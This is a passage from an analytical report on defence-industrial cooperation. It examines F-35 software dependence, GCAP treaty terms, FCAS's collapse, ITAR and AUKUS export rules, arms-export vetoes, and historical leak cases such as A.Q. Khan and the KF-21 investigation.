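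How long a fleet could last without American help is uncertain, and no operator has tested it in a war. Trevithick and Rogoway expect the fleet's usefulness to decline quickly. Bronk told the committee that losing the software network could make the fleet very difficult to operate "in the medium term", which suggests a slower decline. It would depend on how many spares a country held and how intensively it flew its aircraft.

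Bronk also thinks the debate concentrates on the wrong weakness. If Washington wanted to stop Britain from fighting, it could also withhold satellites, electronic warfare support and munitions, and Britain couldn't fight a serious war without them. He would rather European governments focused on jobs they now leave to American forces, such as destroying Russian air defences. This is a strong argument about priorities, but the F-35 still depends on the United States.

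Antrobus gave a different reason not to worry, which is that the partners' industries are so closely connected that removing one would damage the whole programme. About 15 per cent of each F-35 comes from Britain. Turkey's removal shows that this protection has limits, though British firms that hold design knowledge would be harder to replace than the Turkish firms were.

Israel is the only operator that has negotiated an exemption from much of this dependence. It can fly its F-35s outside the ALIS and ODIN network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance at home, though it still needs spare parts from abroad. Israel contributed far less to the jet's development than Britain did. This suggests that the limits on other operators are largely a matter of American policy, and that a customer government can sometimes negotiate freedoms that senior partners do not have.

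The public statements on both sides can therefore be true. Norway could fly its aircraft tomorrow without asking the United States, but it could not keep the fleet fit for combat indefinitely against American wishes.

### Japan's F-2 and the terms of GCAP

Japan had a similar experience with the F-2, a fighter it agreed in the late 1980s to develop with the United States from the American F-16. Washington had pressed Japan not to build a fighter alone. Many in Congress feared the project would help Japan compete with American aircraft makers, and the United States withheld the source code for the F-16's flight-control computers. These computers turn a pilot's movements into movements of the wings and tail, and a jet like the F-16 can't fly without them. Japanese engineers wrote their own code, drawing on earlier research with an experimental aircraft.

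The F-2 agreement also shows how background can affect rights to later work. Japan had to give the United States any improvements it derived from F-16 technology free of charge, while the United States would have to pay for technology Japan had developed separately. The two governments then had to decide which improvements were derived from the F-16.

Japan had also bought the F-35 by the time it planned the F-2's successor. According to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *What the trilateral fighter jet program means for Japan*, Japan made "freedom of modification" a condition of the new project, meaning the ability to repair and update the aircraft on its own judgement. It also wanted enough industry at home to do the work. Marrone (2025), in *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK*, describes GCAP as based on equal rights and investment, along with freedom of action and freedom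 of modification for each country. Tony Osborne of *Aviation Week* told a UK Parliament committee that greater freedom of modification was one of the principles behind the aircraft's design.

The partners have set up two joint bodies to run the programme. The treaty of December 2023 created the government body, the GCAP International Government Organisation, which has its headquarters in Britain. Each country appoints the same number of representatives to its steering committee, and the chair rotates. An agency under the committee manages the work and places the contracts. The treaty text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs requires the agency's chief executive and directors to come from different partner countries, with a balance between them.

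BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and Japan's JAIEC launched a joint company, Edgewing, in June 2025, and each owns a third. According to BAE Systems' brochure *Global Combat Air Programme* (2025), Edgewing is responsible for designing the aircraft and is its design authority for the jet's whole life. No single national company therefore holds the position that Lockheed Martin has in the F-35 programme.

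The treaty requires all three countries to agree before the agency negotiates with a possible new member, before that country joins, and before the treaty is amended or the organisation dissolved. It leaves four matters to a separate arrangement: the steering committee's ordinary decision rules, the approval of each phase, the form of each country's payments and the handling of classified information. Disputes go to consultation, not to a court or arbitrator. A country may leave on 12 months' notice after consultations, but it must meet its commitments until it leaves and continue to protect sensitive information afterwards. The treaty does not provide for expelling a partner.

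The treaty gives the partners less on source data than their public descriptions of GCAP might suggest. Its preamble mentions "national sovereignty and freedom of action", but no article grants a right to modify the aircraft or deals with intellectual property. Article 5 promises to support transfers between partners, but only of items and information "generated within the GCAP", known as foreground. Access to material the companies bring to the programme depends on contracts and other arrangements. One witness told the UK Parliament that agreeing intellectual property rights between firms was a recurring difficulty in joint programmes.

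Having a single design authority is also in some tension with three countries' freedom to modify the aircraft. Suppose Japan wants to fit a missile that Britain and Italy don't use. The treaty lets the agency place contracts for the needs of one or two countries, so Japan could ask the agency to have Edgewing do the work. Japan would then still rely on a company in which it has a one-third share, even though each country keeps its own rules on whether an aircraft is safe to fly. It would have stronger control if Mitsubishi engineers could take the source code, make the change in Japan and have a Japanese authority certify it without Edgewing's approval. The partners' stated principles point towards that arrangement, but the treaty does not guarantee it.

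Each partner must support the others' exports to outside countries as far as possible, subject to its own law and national security. If one objects, Article 50 of the treaty requires high-level consultations "without undue delay" to find a solution. In a debate published by Parallel Parliament, a member of the House of Lords asked what would happen if one partner had an arms ban on the proposed customer. The treaty has no rule for resolving that deadlock.

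Japan had to loosen its own restrictions to make joint exports workable. In March 2024 its government allowed exports of the GCAP fighter to countries outside the programme, saying Japan needed this to contribute on an equal basis with Britain and Italy, according to Overt Defense's *Japan Publishes Global Combat Air Programme Fighter Export Guidelines* (2024). The change applied only to that aircraft. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat says the Cabinet must also approve each export separately, so the other partners can't count on Japanese consent when they negotiate with a buyer.

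The programme's first joint contracts came in 2026. In April the agency gave Edgewing £686 million, which *Edgewing awarded full international GCAP contract* (Jennings, 2026) describes as a bridge to the first full contract. The full contract followed on 3 July and was worth £4.6 billion over 18 months. It pays for the end of the concept and assessment phase and for further detailed design, according to *Next stage of trinational fighter jet programme takes off with £4.6bn contract* (Edgewing, 2026). Britain had promised £8.6 billion over four years in a defence plan published on 30 June.

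Under the July contract, which runs to the end of 2027, the three countries' engineers will produce much more of the data that the partners will later need to share. Each partner has strong bargaining power during this period because the others need its money and engineers to continue. Britain tried to use the same leverage in 2006, when the F-35's design was already well advanced and the British government had planned its new aircraft carriers around the jet. GCAP's terms are more equal, but they won't be seriously tested until one partner asks for a change that the others don't want or won't pay for.

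### Why the Franco-German fighter failed

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. It was to include a new fighter, drones and a secure network connecting them, called the "combat cloud". France's Dassault Aviation was to lead work on the fighter, with Airbus representing Germany and Spain. The companies could not agree on how much authority Dassault should have as leader. The Jerusalem Post's *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* lists control of the next phase and access to intellectual property among the disputes.

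Dassault had a reasonable case. It had designed a complete modern fighter, the Rafale, without foreign partners, and a company responsible for an aircraft's safety needs the power to settle design arguments. It also risked giving its knowledge to a competitor. In 2021 its chief executive, Éric Trappier, asked how the company would be protected if it handed over its existing know-how and the programme was then cancelled. Airbus could reply that Germany and Spain were paying for a shared aircraft and would need enough knowledge to maintain and change it. If Dassault kept the essential design data to itself, the two countries would depend on France to upgrade a jet they had paid to develop.

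President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz gave up on the joint fighter in June 2026. Space War's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan* reports that a German official told AFP both leaders had concluded the companies would not be able to agree. The combat cloud is to continue as a European system. Trappier had worried about cancellation, but Dassault's reluctance to share may have helped to cause it.

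Better terms on intellectual property might not have saved the project. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reports that the two countries also wanted very different aircraft. France needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Merz said that Germany needed neither. He had also questioned whether the German air force needed a new crewed fighter at all. These differences gave each side more reason to fight for control of the design, because whoever led it could favour one country's needs over the other's.

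Germany has yet to choose a replacement. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius expects a decision in principle by the end of March 2027 and wants German industry to have a role (aero.de, *Pistorius*, 2026). Berlin is considering GCAP, but a defence ministry paper reportedly recommends building a jet with Sweden and Spain rather than with Britain (Linnemann, *Schweden oder Briten*, 2026). The choice of partner was still open in mid-November, and Linnemann's *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (2026) reported criticism from Italy.

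If Germany chose GCAP, Britain, Italy and Japan could each veto its entry. They would also have to decide how much of the existing design to share with German engineers, and at what price. That design is foreground for the founders, who paid for it together, but for Germany it would be background owned by others. Airbus could then have to ask three companies for the kind of access it failed to get from Dassault.

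## Export licences and consent to pass technology on

Companies that agree to share a design still need a licence from their governments to transfer it. The licence usually names who may receive the technology and for what purpose, and its conditions can bind recipients for as long as they hold the technology. American licences affect the most programmes because many allied weapons contain American parts or use American data.

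### How US control follows an item

Under the ITAR, the American rules for military items, a foreign company may use what it receives only in the country and for the purpose stated in the licence. It needs the State Department's written approval before giving the item to anyone else or using it for another purpose. Officials call a transfer across a border a re-export and a transfer within one country a retransfer. The rule does not expire, and it covers drawings, software and an engineer's advice as well as hardware.

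The item also remains controlled after someone builds it into a larger product. If a European armoured vehicle contains one ITAR-controlled American sensor, its maker generally needs US consent to export the vehicle, however small the sensor's share of the price. Exporters call this the "see-through rule" because US officials look through the finished product to its parts. The EAR, which cover civilian items with military uses, are less strict. They generally disregard controlled American content that makes up no more than 25 per cent of a foreign product's value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations. The ITAR have no such minimum, though they waive prior approval for some less sensitive components going to the governments of NATO members and a few other allies.

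In *AUKUS enablers*, Greenwalt and Corben call this effect "taint" and argue that it has long discouraged allies and commercial firms from developing technology with the Pentagon. A company that avoids American parts needs only its own government's permission to export. Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI told a UK parliamentary committee that "ITAR-free" had become something of a selling point, particularly in Europe (Export Compliance Daily, *AUKUS-ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears*).

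Without the see-through rule, however, a buyer could evade US controls by building a restricted part into another product. In April 1999 the State Department cut back the licensing exemption for Canada, a close ally, after what it described as unauthorised exports and re-exports of American equipment. It expanded the exemption again in 2001, once Canada had tightened its own controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026). The United States had used licence-free access to get Canada to change its law, and it used the same approach with AUKUS.

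Nationality complicates transfers even within one company. The ITAR take account of every citizenship a person holds, so a British firm may need to consider an engineer's second passport before showing her an American drawing. An exemption lets foreign employers share unclassified items with such staff if, for example, those staff hold a security clearance from the host government. Otherwise the company can screen them for ties to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. This has been awkward for employers in Britain and Australia, where the law restricts treating staff differently because of their national origin.

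### One drawing, three countries

Suppose an American firm has an unclassified drawing of a gearbox that turns the turret of an armoured vehicle, and that the gearbox is on the US list of controlled military items. A British partner is designing the turret and wants an Australian subcontractor to make the gearbox. Without the AUKUS exemption, the transfer would go roughly like this:

1. The American firm drafts a manufacturing licence agreement, which sets out who may receive the drawing, what they may make from it and where they may sell the result. It submits the agreement to the State Department.
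2. Officials there consult the Pentagon, and may approve the agreement with conditions. They must also notify Congress if its value is high enough.
3. The American firm sends the drawing to Britain with a notice that US law controls it. The British firm works out which of its employees may open the file.
4. The British firm sends the drawing to Australia. If the agreement does not name the Australian subcontractor, the British firm first needs American approval, even if the American firm is happy for the drawing to go. It must also comply with British export law.
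5. The subcontractor makes the gearbox. Although the metal and labour are Australian, the gearbox falls under US rules because the design information came from the United States. The agreement must therefore allow its delivery to Britain.
6. The British firm installs the gearbox and finds a buyer for the vehicle in, say, Brazil. It now needs US consent for a sale between a British company and a Brazilian army.

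Most of the delay comes from unforeseen changes. A well-drafted agreement can name the Australian firm at the start, but a joint project often has to replace a supplier or find a new customer, and each change can require another application. The American government also learns about the commercial plans of allied companies that may be competing with American ones for the same order.

### The same drawing under the AUKUS exemption

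Congress ordered a partial exemption for Australia and Britain in the defence authorisation act for 2024, on condition that their export controls were comparable to America's. The US State Department (2024) implemented the exemption through an interim rule, issued in August 2024 and effective from 1 September. The final version, the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), was issued and took effect on 30 December 2025.

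Under the exemption, the American firm could send the turret drawing to Britain without applying for a licence, and the British firm could send it on to Australia. The finished gearbox could return the same way. The companies would have to check several things first.

The exemption applies only if every company involved in a transaction is eligible. American firms qualify if they are registered with the State Department and not barred from receiving licences. British and Australian firms must become "authorised users", which means agreeing to compliance terms and passing a review by their own government and the United States. More than 700 had done so by the end of 2025. If the Australian subcontractor sent the gearbox for heat treatment at a workshop that was not an authorised user, the companies would need another form of approval for that transaction.

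The transfer must also be to or within the physical territory of the three countries. The British partner could not use this exemption to send the drawing to its own office in Germany. Companies had asked for wider coverage so that they could support troops abroad, and the final rule partly met that request with a separate exemption for contractors working with or alongside the three countries' armed forces. That exemption applies to equipment that the United States originally exported under a licence or other approval.

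The drawing must not concern anything on the Excluded Technology List, which covers items the United States considers too sensitive for licence-free transfer or has to control under international commitments. These include many missile technologies, some features that stop a recipient from opening a sealed unit, and information about submarines. One company objected that the submarine entry would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS, but the department kept it. The exemption also doesn't cover large transfers that require notice to Congress, or the manufacture abroad of "significant military equipment", a category for especially sensitive weapons and components. The turret gearbox would need to stay within these limits too.

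The exemption does not affect the Brazilian sale. The State Department confirmed that anything made from technical data sent under the exemption is still subject to American retransfer rules, and that a re-export from Britain to a fourth country still needs the department's authorisation. It rejected a proposal to let AUKUS partners approve transfers to other NATO or Five Eyes countries themselves. The three allies can therefore move many items freely among themselves, but they still need American approval to pass American technology on to anyone else.

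American control can extend to information that came from Australia. A company asked the department about an American firm advising the Australian defence department on a classified electronic system, using only classified information that Australia had supplied. The American department replied that classified services directly related to such systems need a licence even if the firm transfers no American hardware or data, because the department has an interest in how American expertise is used. It added that using classified information does not by itself make a service classified.

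The reform is more generous to dual nationals. Eligible employers may share classified items with a British or Australian employee who holds another citizenship if any of the three governments has cleared that person to the equivalent of the American "Secret" level or higher. Separate rules on protecting classified information still apply, so a cleared engineer may have to wait for a secure computer or an approved building.

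The three governments did not write these standards together. Greenwalt and Corben point out that Australia changed its law to resemble American controls more closely, although Australian officials had argued that their rules were already comparable. Some companies feared that Australia would copy the ITAR's faults along with its protections. They also had to plan for the possibility that the United States would suspend the arrangement, as it had partly done with Canada.

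### How much trade needs no licence

Greenwalt and Corben estimated in August 2024 that the reforms in all three countries would free 70 to 80 per cent of trilateral defence trade from licensing. For trade between Australia and the United States, they put the figure at about 70 per cent by volume and 80 per cent by value. They made these forecasts before any company had used the new American exemption.

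It is not entirely clear what total these percentages are based on. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of US-Australian defence trade goes through Foreign Military Sales, the government-to-government channel. The Congressional Research Service explains that the ITAR do not apply to those sales, so an exemption from ITAR licences may affect a smaller share of total trade than "80 per cent by value" suggests. Greenwalt and Corben urged the United States to clarify how the exemption would apply to government sales.

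The US State Department later compared actual licence requests for Australia and Britain over three months with the Excluded Technology List and found that the list would rule out about 18 per cent of them. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. That is much faster than the six to nine months that some British interviewees described to Moore and colleagues in 2011, though those complaints concerned a wider range of decisions.

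The other 82 per cent is a share of requests, so it does not show how much trade now moves freely. The department counted every request equally regardless of value, so one for a simple spare part counted as much as one for an advanced sensor. Some requests that passed the list may have failed another condition, such as the rule that every party be eligible. Companies already using the exemption had no reason to file a request, and those that expected a refusal may never have proposed a project. The number of transfers companies have made under the exemption would be a better measure of its effect, but the department has not published it.

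Officials and companies have judged the reform differently. Fred Thomas, a member of the UK House of Commons Defence Committee, said at a hearing in September 2025 that Ministry of Defence officials were "very proud" of their work on it. He said companies were telling the committee that despite the approved list, "we still cannot really do anything". His colleague Ian Roome had heard that AUKUS was losing credibility because it had produced so little.

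Thomas was passing on what companies had told him, and he gave no count of blocked projects. But Sophia Gaston of King's College London offered the committee a plausible explanation of how both sides could be right. She called the ITAR reforms "really significant" but said that the three countries had not solved more basic problems, especially security clearances and the recognition of each other's classifications. A company may no longer need a licence to send a file to its Australian branch, yet still have nobody there whose clearance the other government accepts. By this account, officials were measuring the removal of licensing requirements, while companies were still held up by these other problems.

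The final rule did little to address the complaint that the most useful technology remained off limits. It did not extend the exemption to a broader range of items, according to *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The State Department promised to review the list of excluded items every year for five years. It had also been speeding up every licence application for Australia and Britain while companies learned the new system, but now did so only for exports that no exemption covers.

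### Pillar II's first signature project

The excluded list matters most for Pillar II of AUKUS, where the partners are supposed to invent new technology together. Greenwalt and Corben warned in 2024 that the reforms could leave Pillar II sharing older military technology more easily than new technology. By then, the partners had run trials of autonomous systems and were close to deploying a common AI algorithm to process data from their maritime and aerial surveillance. They had not yet chosen a large joint project.

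On 30 May 2026, almost five years after AUKUS began, its three defence ministers announced plans to develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery starting in 2027 (US Department of War, *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*). The payloads will include sensors and weapons that all three countries' undersea drones can carry, for jobs such as protecting seabed cables and hunting submarines. Britain promised £150 million. Its defence secretary, John Healey, admitted that AUKUS had "talked too much and delivered too little", but said this had now changed.

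The project soon ran into the problem Greenwalt and Corben had described. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026), a law firm's note published two days later, points out that the excluded list includes classified payloads for undersea drones and techniques for making the drones harder to detect. The most sensitive part of the joint work could therefore still need ordinary licences. The ministers promised to narrow the list but had not published an amendment when the note appeared.

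Such payloads could reasonably stay on the list at first. The partners have more to lose if an adversary learns how their drones avoid detection than if it obtains a turret gearbox, and a 17-day wait would be tolerable in a project lasting years. But engineers developing something new don't know in advance what they will need to send. If every unexpected result can lead to another application, even quick decisions will slow the work. Joint testers of an AI model would have a similar problem, because the findings they most need to discuss are often ones nobody predicted.

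### Germany's veto on Eurofighters for Saudi Arabia

The AUKUS rules let the United States make the final decision on where its technology goes. In the Eurofighter programme, four governments have that power, because Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain each license the export of parts made in their own factories. BAE Systems leads sales to Saudi Arabia, which ordered 72 aircraft in 2007 and signed a memorandum of intent for 48 more in March 2018. British workers would assemble the new jets, but German factories make essential parts, including the centre fuselage.

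Germany's governing parties agreed in early 2018 to stop approving arms exports to countries directly involved in the war in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition was carrying out air strikes. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October, Germany halted all arms exports to Saudi Arabia. The British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked his German counterpart to exempt joint European projects. Germany relaxed the ban for some jointly produced equipment in 2019, with conditions, but kept blocking the sale of more Eurofighters.

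Chancellor Olaf Scholz was still refusing to allow the sale in July 2023. In January 2024, Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock said that Germany would no longer block it, and pointed out that Saudi Arabia had been shooting down missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired at Israel. By then almost six years had passed since the memorandum of intent. Britain had been willing to sell for most of that time, and neither Italy nor Spain had objected in the same way.

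Germany had a serious reason to object, because its parts would have gone into aircraft that could bomb Yemen, and a government remains responsible for its exports even when an ally does the final assembly. Its concern was not unusual. In June 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that British ministers had acted unlawfully by failing to assess whether Saudi forces had broken international humanitarian law in past attacks. For about a year afterwards, Britain granted no new licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen.

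Britain could reply that it had invested in the Eurofighter expecting exports, which spread fixed costs over more aircraft and keep factories open between orders from the partners' own air forces. Germany had also changed its policy after the partners had built the aircraft and sold it to the same customer. The veto made other companies wary, and some European manufacturers began to talk about "German-free" weapons, much as they talked about ITAR-free ones. If a partner uses its veto often, its allies may leave it out of the next project.

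France and Germany agreed in 2019 to limit when each could block the other's arms exports. For weapons they develop together, neither may oppose the other's exports unless a sale would harm its direct interests or national security, and it must object within a set time. Under ordinary licensing, a government can block a sale by leaving an application unanswered. For other French or German products, a small share of the partner's components does not normally justify a refusal. Britain was not then a party, so the agreement could not help it sell Eurofighters. The GCAP treaty, by comparison, relies on consultation if its members disagree.

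### F-35 parts for Israel

Although Germany could stop its partners from selling Eurofighters, F-35 partners have found it hard to keep their parts from reaching Israel, which buys the aircraft but is not a partner in the programme. Israel can draw on the Global Spares Pool, a common stock of parts that the United States manages for all operators. British factories supply both this pool and the assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan.

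On 2 September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. Ministers had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law there and might use British equipment in a serious violation of it. But they exempted F-35 components, except those that a company could identify as going to Israel. The human rights organisation Al-Haq challenged this "F-35 carve-out" in the High Court.

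*Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn, 2025) sets out the government's reasoning. Britain could prevent direct shipments to Israel, but generally couldn't tell which country would receive a part once it entered the shared pool. The defence secretary advised that the programme's founding memorandum made it impossible to cut off Israel without affecting everyone else, and that a wider suspension, even a brief one, would disrupt the aircraft NATO relied on to deter Russia. Ministers also considered asking the other partners to stop supplying Israel, but decided the request had no realistic chance of success.

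Britain's dilemma arose partly from its importance to the programme. It is the only supplier of many critical F-35 components, including ejection seats, so it could disrupt the whole fleet but had no way to target a single operator. The court described its options as accepting the carve-out or withdrawing from the programme, a "blunt choice" quoted in GDN Online's *Court rejects NGO’s challenge over F-35 parts to Israel*. A less important supplier might have been able to withdraw its parts with less damage, but also with less effect.

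Males and Steyn refused to let the challenge proceed, and the Court of Appeal (2025) upheld that result in November. The High Court was unwilling to overrule ministers on whether the exports were lawful under international law, so these rulings do not establish that every export was lawful. Outsiders also cannot fully check why Britain was unable to exclude Israel, because the memorandum remained secret and the judges heard the detailed explanation in a closed part of the case. The judges found the government's decision rational, which does not mean that no better arrangement was possible.

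Britain has since become stricter about other arms exports to Israel. Eichner (2026), in *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens*, reports that Britain has refused more than 50 further licence applications since the 2024 suspension. Parts for the F-35 supply chain remain largely exempt.

Denmark had even less control over F-35 parts stored at its own Skrydstrup air base. The United States keeps spares there that Danish F-35s can use or American managers can order sent elsewhere. In a written answer to the Danish parliament, Folketinget, Defence Minister Troels Lund Poulsen (2024) said that the United States owned these parts and decided how to distribute them, and that Denmark could not refuse a particular destination. Records published by Folketinget show that Danish defence employees had prepared parts with Israeli delivery addresses for dispatch.

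In October 2025 the Danish Ministry of Defence (2025) confirmed that parts had gone from Skrydstrup to Israel. It said they needed no Danish export licence because they remained American property, and that the United States would be responsible for export control if it later transferred ownership to another state. Canada's defence department described the same ownership rule to reporters, saying that a pooled spare becomes Canadian property only when installed on a Canadian aircraft, according to 19FortyFive's *Allies Never Truly ‘Own’ Their US-Made F-35 Stealth Fighters*.

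Ownership determines when a partner can give or withhold consent. A country may license a part when a factory there sends it to the spares pool, but the part already belongs to the United States by the time Israel asks for it. If allied AI testers put their findings into a shared database on similar terms, a contributor might be unable to stop a particular government from reading its findings later.

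Denmark's position was still partly a choice. In June 2025, the Danish Ministry of Defence (2025) said that blocking American shipments would in effect block the agreed cooperation, and that the government would not do so because the programme was too important to Danish defence. It also acknowledged that its legal assessment had not covered whether Denmark could stay in the programme if it blocked them. According to Justice Info's *Danish Supreme Court rejects case on arms sales to Israel*, the court ruled that four humanitarian groups had no right to bring a case against Danish arms exports. The court did not rule on the exports themselves.

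The Netherlands, which hosts one of the three regional warehouses for American-owned F-35 parts, stopped sending them to Israel after an appeal court ordered it to in February 2024. The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) ruled in October that the decision belonged to the minister, not the judges, and gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence. The government then kept the ban for another six months while continuing to send parts to other countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Netherlands puts sale of F-35 parts to Israel on hold*.

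The Netherlands kept its place in the F-35 programme despite its ban, which weakens Denmark's claim that it could not refuse. Israel may not have lost many parts because of the ban. Dutch government lawyers had argued that the United States could ship them from elsewhere, UNB reported. The Netherlands could stop shipments from its own warehouse, but it could not stop parts made in Dutch factories from reaching Israel through an American one.

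## How partners worked together without exposing secrets

An export licence specifies who may receive a technology, but it can't stop the recipient's engineers from copying files. Partners therefore also try to arrange their work so that fewer people need to see the secrets.

Information leaks when it reaches someone its owner has not authorised to have it. An insider with a valid pass may take it, or it may escape through a subcontractor, where security is often weaker and the programme's managers know less about the staff. A partner can also do damage without a leak, by learning something with permission and later using it in its own project. Guards and passwords cannot prevent this, so the other partners can limit it only through what they agree to show and what the treaty lets each member do with the knowledge.

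### Khan and the Dutch subcontractor

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235, the kind that reactors and bombs need. A plant runs thousands of these machines in sequence. Uranium must be enriched much further for a bomb than for a power station.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got close to this technology in 1972, when he joined FDO, a Dutch laboratory subcontracted by Urenco's Dutch partner. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* describes the security check on him as very light. Khan said on a questionnaire that he planned to become Dutch, and he listed his South African wife as a Dutch citizen.

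Under the three Urenco governments' rules, citizens of any other country could see confidential information only if the governments' joint committee expressly agreed. That should have stopped Khan, but Norman Lamont, a British energy minister, told Parliament that nobody had asked the committee about him (Hansard (1979), the official record of debates).

*Part 1* (2021) summarises a British government file on the affair, which gives conflicting accounts of Khan's clearance. In one, he was not allowed to see anything above "restricted" but worked on secret papers after a misunderstanding. In another, the Dutch had cleared him to "secret", and a security officer later had to retire for failing to tell the committee. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge, and he and his wife worked on documents at home. He was also seen in the production area with a writing pad, and asked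 colleagues to photograph drawings for him.

A Dutch official told Time that Khan had used the German papers to compile a list of the plant's suppliers. The list was valuable because Pakistan had little of the industry needed to make the parts itself. In 1976 Van Doorne Transmissie, a company in Tilburg, supplied Pakistan with 6,200 steel tubes suitable for centrifuge casings. According to an American embassy cable in the National Security Archive's *The Khan Affair*, a Dutch law student found out the company's name, which the official Dutch report had left out.

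The Dutch took Khan off centrifuge work in 1975, and he went back to Pakistan that year. From there he kept asking former colleagues for more information. The joint committee heard nothing about his departure or the suspected breach until long afterwards. Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, after stories appeared in the press, and received it in October.

Those four years may have mattered because Pakistan was also buying inverters, electrical devices that can control the speed of a centrifuge, and Britain did not restrict their export until November 1978. Tam Dalyell, the MP who brought the case to Parliament, argued that if officials had been told earlier about Khan's activities, they might have seen sooner why Pakistan wanted the inverters.

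Lamont said the Dutch had given no satisfactory explanation for their silence. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975, later said the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him and learn more, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. This is one politician's recollection, and it would better explain why the Dutch did not arrest Khan than why they kept the news from Britain and West Germany. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because of procedural mistakes.

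The public learned the extent of the loss slowly. In February 1980, the Dutch government sent its parliament a report and expressed deep regret (Hansard (1980)). This was an adapted version. The original, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), stayed secret until ministries released it in December 2005. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign group, points to a secret July 1979 finding that Khan also had access to a newer centrifuge then under development. The group cites experts who saw parts of that design in the Pakistani machine that smugglers later sold to Iran and Libya.

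Khan's job with a subcontractor made it much easier for him to become an insider. The partners already had the right rule about foreigners, but each government applied the common rules on its own territory (Hansard, 1979), and the others had little way of noticing when one failed to. *Part 1* adds that ordinary clearance was the wrong test, because it assessed whether a person could be trusted with state secrets and was not designed to stop nuclear technology from spreading to new countries.

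### The KF-21 investigation

South Korea's KF-21 fighter programme shows how hard it can be to find out afterwards whether a partner's staff took anything important. In January 2016, Indonesia agreed to pay roughly 1.7 trillion won, about 20 per cent of the development cost, in exchange for technology (Yang, *Will Indonesia Ultimately Walk Away from the KF-21 Joint Development?*). Its state aircraft company, PTDI, sent engineers to work at Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), the jet's developer.

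In January 2024, an Indonesian engineer working on the KF-21 fighter was caught trying to leave with a USB device containing data on the aircraft. According to Daum's *Indonesian engineers probed over attempted theft of KF-21 fighter jet data*, the South Korean procurement agency said two engineers were suspected of trying to save classified project data on a USB device, and both had to stay in the country during the investigation. The agency and two intelligence services could not take the investigation far enough on their own, so they asked the police to take over (The Korea Times, 2024).

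The case ended in May 2025 without a trial. Prosecutors cleared the Indonesians of breaking three laws, on defence technology, arms procurement and foreign trade. They suspended the indictment under a fourth law, on unfair competition. In South Korea, this usually means that prosecutors see grounds for a charge but choose not to bring it. Kim gives the number of engineers as five in *KF-21 Data Leak Investigation Concludes Without Prosecution*.

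This outcome is weak evidence either way, because KAI, the apparent victim, had petitioned for leniency to help settle the dispute over Indonesia's payments. Some people in the industry suspected that Indonesia had already taken the technology it wanted and so could afford to pay less. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Indonesia had asked to delay its payments before the USB device turned up.

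In June 2025 South Korea and Indonesia agreed that Indonesia would contribute less, 600 billion won, and receive less technology in return. Indonesia has since paid that sum and dropped its plan to build 48 KF-21 jets at home, and is to receive one prototype (Chavez (2026), in *Indonesia drops KF-21 co-production plans, eying stock warplanes instead*). A Korean diplomat nonetheless said that the experience had strengthened trust and that Seoul remained open to joint projects (Indra (2026), in *South Korea open to future defense co-development with Jakarta*).

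KAI had foreign engineers working in the building where it was designing the aircraft, so protecting its secrets depended largely on those engineers obeying the rules and on guards catching any who didn't. Other partnerships have tried to limit the damage from a breach by keeping the most sensitive knowledge from the partner's staff altogether.

### Urenco's committee and sealed centrifuges

Urenco's governments first responded to the Khan affair by tightening supervision. In 1979 the joint committee judged the existing rules adequate in principle but arranged to monitor more closely how each country applied them, through regular reports to its members from all three security authorities.

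Protecting secrets became harder when the French company Areva wanted to replace its old enrichment plant with centrifuges. Urenco and Areva agreed to jointly own a manufacturer, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), while still competing to sell enriched uranium. ETC develops the centrifuges and supplies them as sealed units. The plant's staff feed in uranium gas, collect the enriched gas and watch for failures, but they don't open the machines or receive the drawings. This allowed Areva to own half of ETC without learning how to make centrifuges.

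The Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005 by Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands, made this separation a legal duty. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007) requires the governments to ensure that nobody gets classified information merely by holding shares in ETC. A committee with one representative from each government supervises the company and makes every decision unanimously. The committee must approve any transfer of the technology outside the four countries and any change in who controls ETC, and it can give the company binding orders.

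Several of the security rules address what went wrong with Khan. Citizens of other countries still need the committee's consent to see information graded confidential or higher. A national agency that loses classified information, or reasonably suspects a loss, must promptly tell the committee and the other three agencies, and later report what it found and corrected. Secret documents must be counted every year. Visitors to a restricted area need written accreditation in advance, stating how long it lasts and the highest classification they may see. Only the country where a breach occurred can prosecute, but the others may send it evidence.

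The treaty also lets any government involved in a dispute ask for binding arbitration if negotiation fails, unless another objects on security grounds. The F-35 test agreement and the GCAP treaty provide only for consultation.

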